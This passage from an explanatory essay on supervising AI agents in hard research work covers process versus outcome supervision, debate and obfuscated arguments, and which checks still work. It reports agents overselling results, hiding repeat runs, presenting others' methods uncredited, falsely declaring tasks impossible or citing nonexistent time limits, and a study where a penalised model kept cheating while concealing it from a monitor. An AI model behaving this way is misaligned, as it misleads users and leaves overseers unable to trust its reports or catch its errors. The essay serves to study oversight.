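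His use of the models is far from typical, because he gives them very hard tasks and often leaves them running unsupervised for a long time. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to see much less of this. He had mostly used Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and some people told him that Codex oversells less. He also grants that in many of his examples he can't tell misaligned motives from a lack of ability.

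Ordinary coding sessions partly support the caveat. Transluce found some overselling in about a third of these sessions, but severe overselling in fewer than 2%.

Anthropic's own assessments were more favourable, describing Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far on almost every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt replies that a company can improve its scores on a fixed set of tests while the problem moves to harder tasks, since models misbehave most near the limit of their abilities. His reply is hard to refute because harder tasks are always available, but it implies that newer models will still oversell their results on difficult open-ended work, which can be tested.

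The Epoch AI results from six months later fit that prediction. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every physics calculation that had a definite answer, but on an open-ended research task it presented a reworked version of someone else's method without naming the original. One research task is weak evidence for a general tendency, and the April 2027 date for his forecasts has not yet arrived.

### Supervising the process or the outcome

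Researchers who study scalable oversight (the supervision of AI work that people cannot fully check) have long disagreed about whether to supervise the outcome or the process that leads to it. In training, *outcome supervision* rewards a model for its final result, and *process supervision* rewards it for the individual steps.

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit research lab, argued that people should build AI systems from steps they can understand and supervise directly. Some outcomes, such as whether a policy works over several decades, take too long to wait for. A system trained to score well on a measured outcome may also learn to game the measure.

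Process supervision requires people to judge many steps instead of one answer, and they may reject a good method because it is unfamiliar. Outcome supervision leaves the model free to find a better method, much as work with a harmless deviation can still pass an acceptance test.

Two early experiments compared the approaches on mathematics problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that both gave similar rates of wrong final answers on school-level problems. But among solutions with a correct final answer, feedback on steps helped reduce the share with faulty reasoning from 14.0%, the previous best result, to 3.4%. Solutions that reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning resemble the invoice job in which an average rate happens to give the right total.

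Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained one model to score each step and another to score whole solutions, then used each to pick the best of many attempts. The step-scoring model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the whole-solution model.

Later developers nevertheless relied heavily on outcomes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned much of its reasoning from rewards for correct final answers. DeepSeek had also tried scoring individual steps, but steps were hard to define and judge, and the model could easily exploit the scorer. Rewarding final answers suits mathematics and programming, where many answers can be checked, but it does not show how to train a model for work without checkable answers.

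Supervising written reasoning can also backfire. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, which left a monitor with less evidence. Models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes monitoring harder still.

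Schwartz ended up supervising the process because no answer key existed. He examined formulas, code and intermediate results, which remain available even if a model never writes down its reasons, but which take longer to read than an explanation.

### Debate between models

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to reduce how much a human reviewer has to read. Two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and each is rewarded for winning. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. The judge does not have to search the whole work for errors, because one debater has a reason to find them and point out the most important ones.

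For the uncertainty band, one model would defend the figure and the other would attack it. The attacker could claim that the band leaves out the hard variations and cite the part of the plotting script where they should be. Schwartz would then have to check only a few lines of code instead of the whole project. If the attacker invented a fault, the defender could cite the same lines to refute it.

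This works only if both models have the files and the log. With only the finished plot, they could argue about whether the band looked too narrow, but neither could prove its case.

Experiments support the importance of such evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about stories that only the debating models could read, and software marked which of the models' quotations were genuine. These judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% in a simple baseline without one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge lacked. When the debaters and the judge had the same access, results were mixed on whether debate was better than letting the judge answer directly.

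A substitution is close to the favourable case because the agent's files contain a fact that the user has not seen and that a debater can quote. The copied formula is much less favourable because the models had the relevant pages and still did not identify the error.

#### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can present a long argument that contains an error without either debater knowing where it is. The honest debater may be confident that the conclusion is false but unable to identify the faulty step.

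Suppose a derivation has 100 steps and exactly one is wrong. An honest debater who can challenge only one step, and has to guess which, will find the error 1% of the time. The judge can't reject every long derivation, because a correct one may be just as long and look the same.

The judge also cannot accept an argument just because each step seems sound. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%. Few people could tell a 99% step from a 99.9% step, but whether the judge should believe the conclusion depends on that difference.

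Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model divides a claim into smaller ones, and a second model gives a probability for each, so the second can express doubt without locating the flaw. Their proof that an honest debater can succeed requires a form of stability, meaning that the conclusion must not depend on very small changes in those probabilities. The 100-step derivation would fail that condition. In such a case, independent evidence helps more than a longer argument, which is one reason physicists test a derivation against special cases they already understand.

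### Which checks still work

When nobody can check the whole result, each check has to target something narrower. The table applies the four main checks to three failures from the physics paper and the Epoch AI test.

| Check | Missing uncertainty term | Unreported repeat runs | Copied formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Can name the three terms in advance | Can limit the number of runs | Can require a new derivation and name the cross-checks |
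| Test of the result | Misses it, because the plot looks normal | Misses them, unless someone repeats the experiment | May catch it through known special cases |
| Record of the run | Contains the code with the term left out | Lists every run | May show where the formula came from, but not that it is wrong here |
| Contract enforced by software | Can reject a figure that lacks a term | Can add the number of runs to the report | Can demand a derivation, but can't judge it |

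Plan approval is most useful here for choosing the checks. Schwartz's 102-task plan did not prevent the substitutions, but once he named a standard cross-check, Claude could run it in minutes. An expert who is already reading the plan could add such cross-checks before the work starts, along with the result each should give. Passing them would not prove the paper right, since a wrong formula can still behave correctly in the cases tested.

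Records are the most reliable of the four, because software can report what the agent did, such as whether the script included a term or how many times the agent trained a model, even when nobody knows the right answer. Deciding which facts matter is difficult. A log from Schwartz's project might show that Claude had copied a formula from a different physical system without changing it. Physicists often reuse known formulas, so it would still take a specialist to see that this one needed changing.

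The contract clause that allows the agent to stop needs more care here than it did for the invoices. The bank's refusal was easy to confirm, but a claim that a calculation is impossible may not be. In the part of TheoPhysEval without web access, GPT-6 Astra wrongly rejected two problems as impossible. Greenblatt also reports that some agents described difficult results as out of reach when they probably were not, and that others cited time limits that did not exist. The contract could require an agent that stops to show which step failed and what it tried, which would make a false claim harder to maintain.

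Someone also has to decide which parts of a long project to read. Suppose 5 of 102 tasks contain a substitution and a reviewer examines 20 at random. The chance of finding at least one is about 67%, so a random sample is a reasonable way to learn whether an agent is cutting corners. But if only one task is wrong, the chance of finding it is about 20%. The copied formula was a single error that everything else depended on, so a reviewer with limited time should read the steps that most of the others depend on before sampling the rest.
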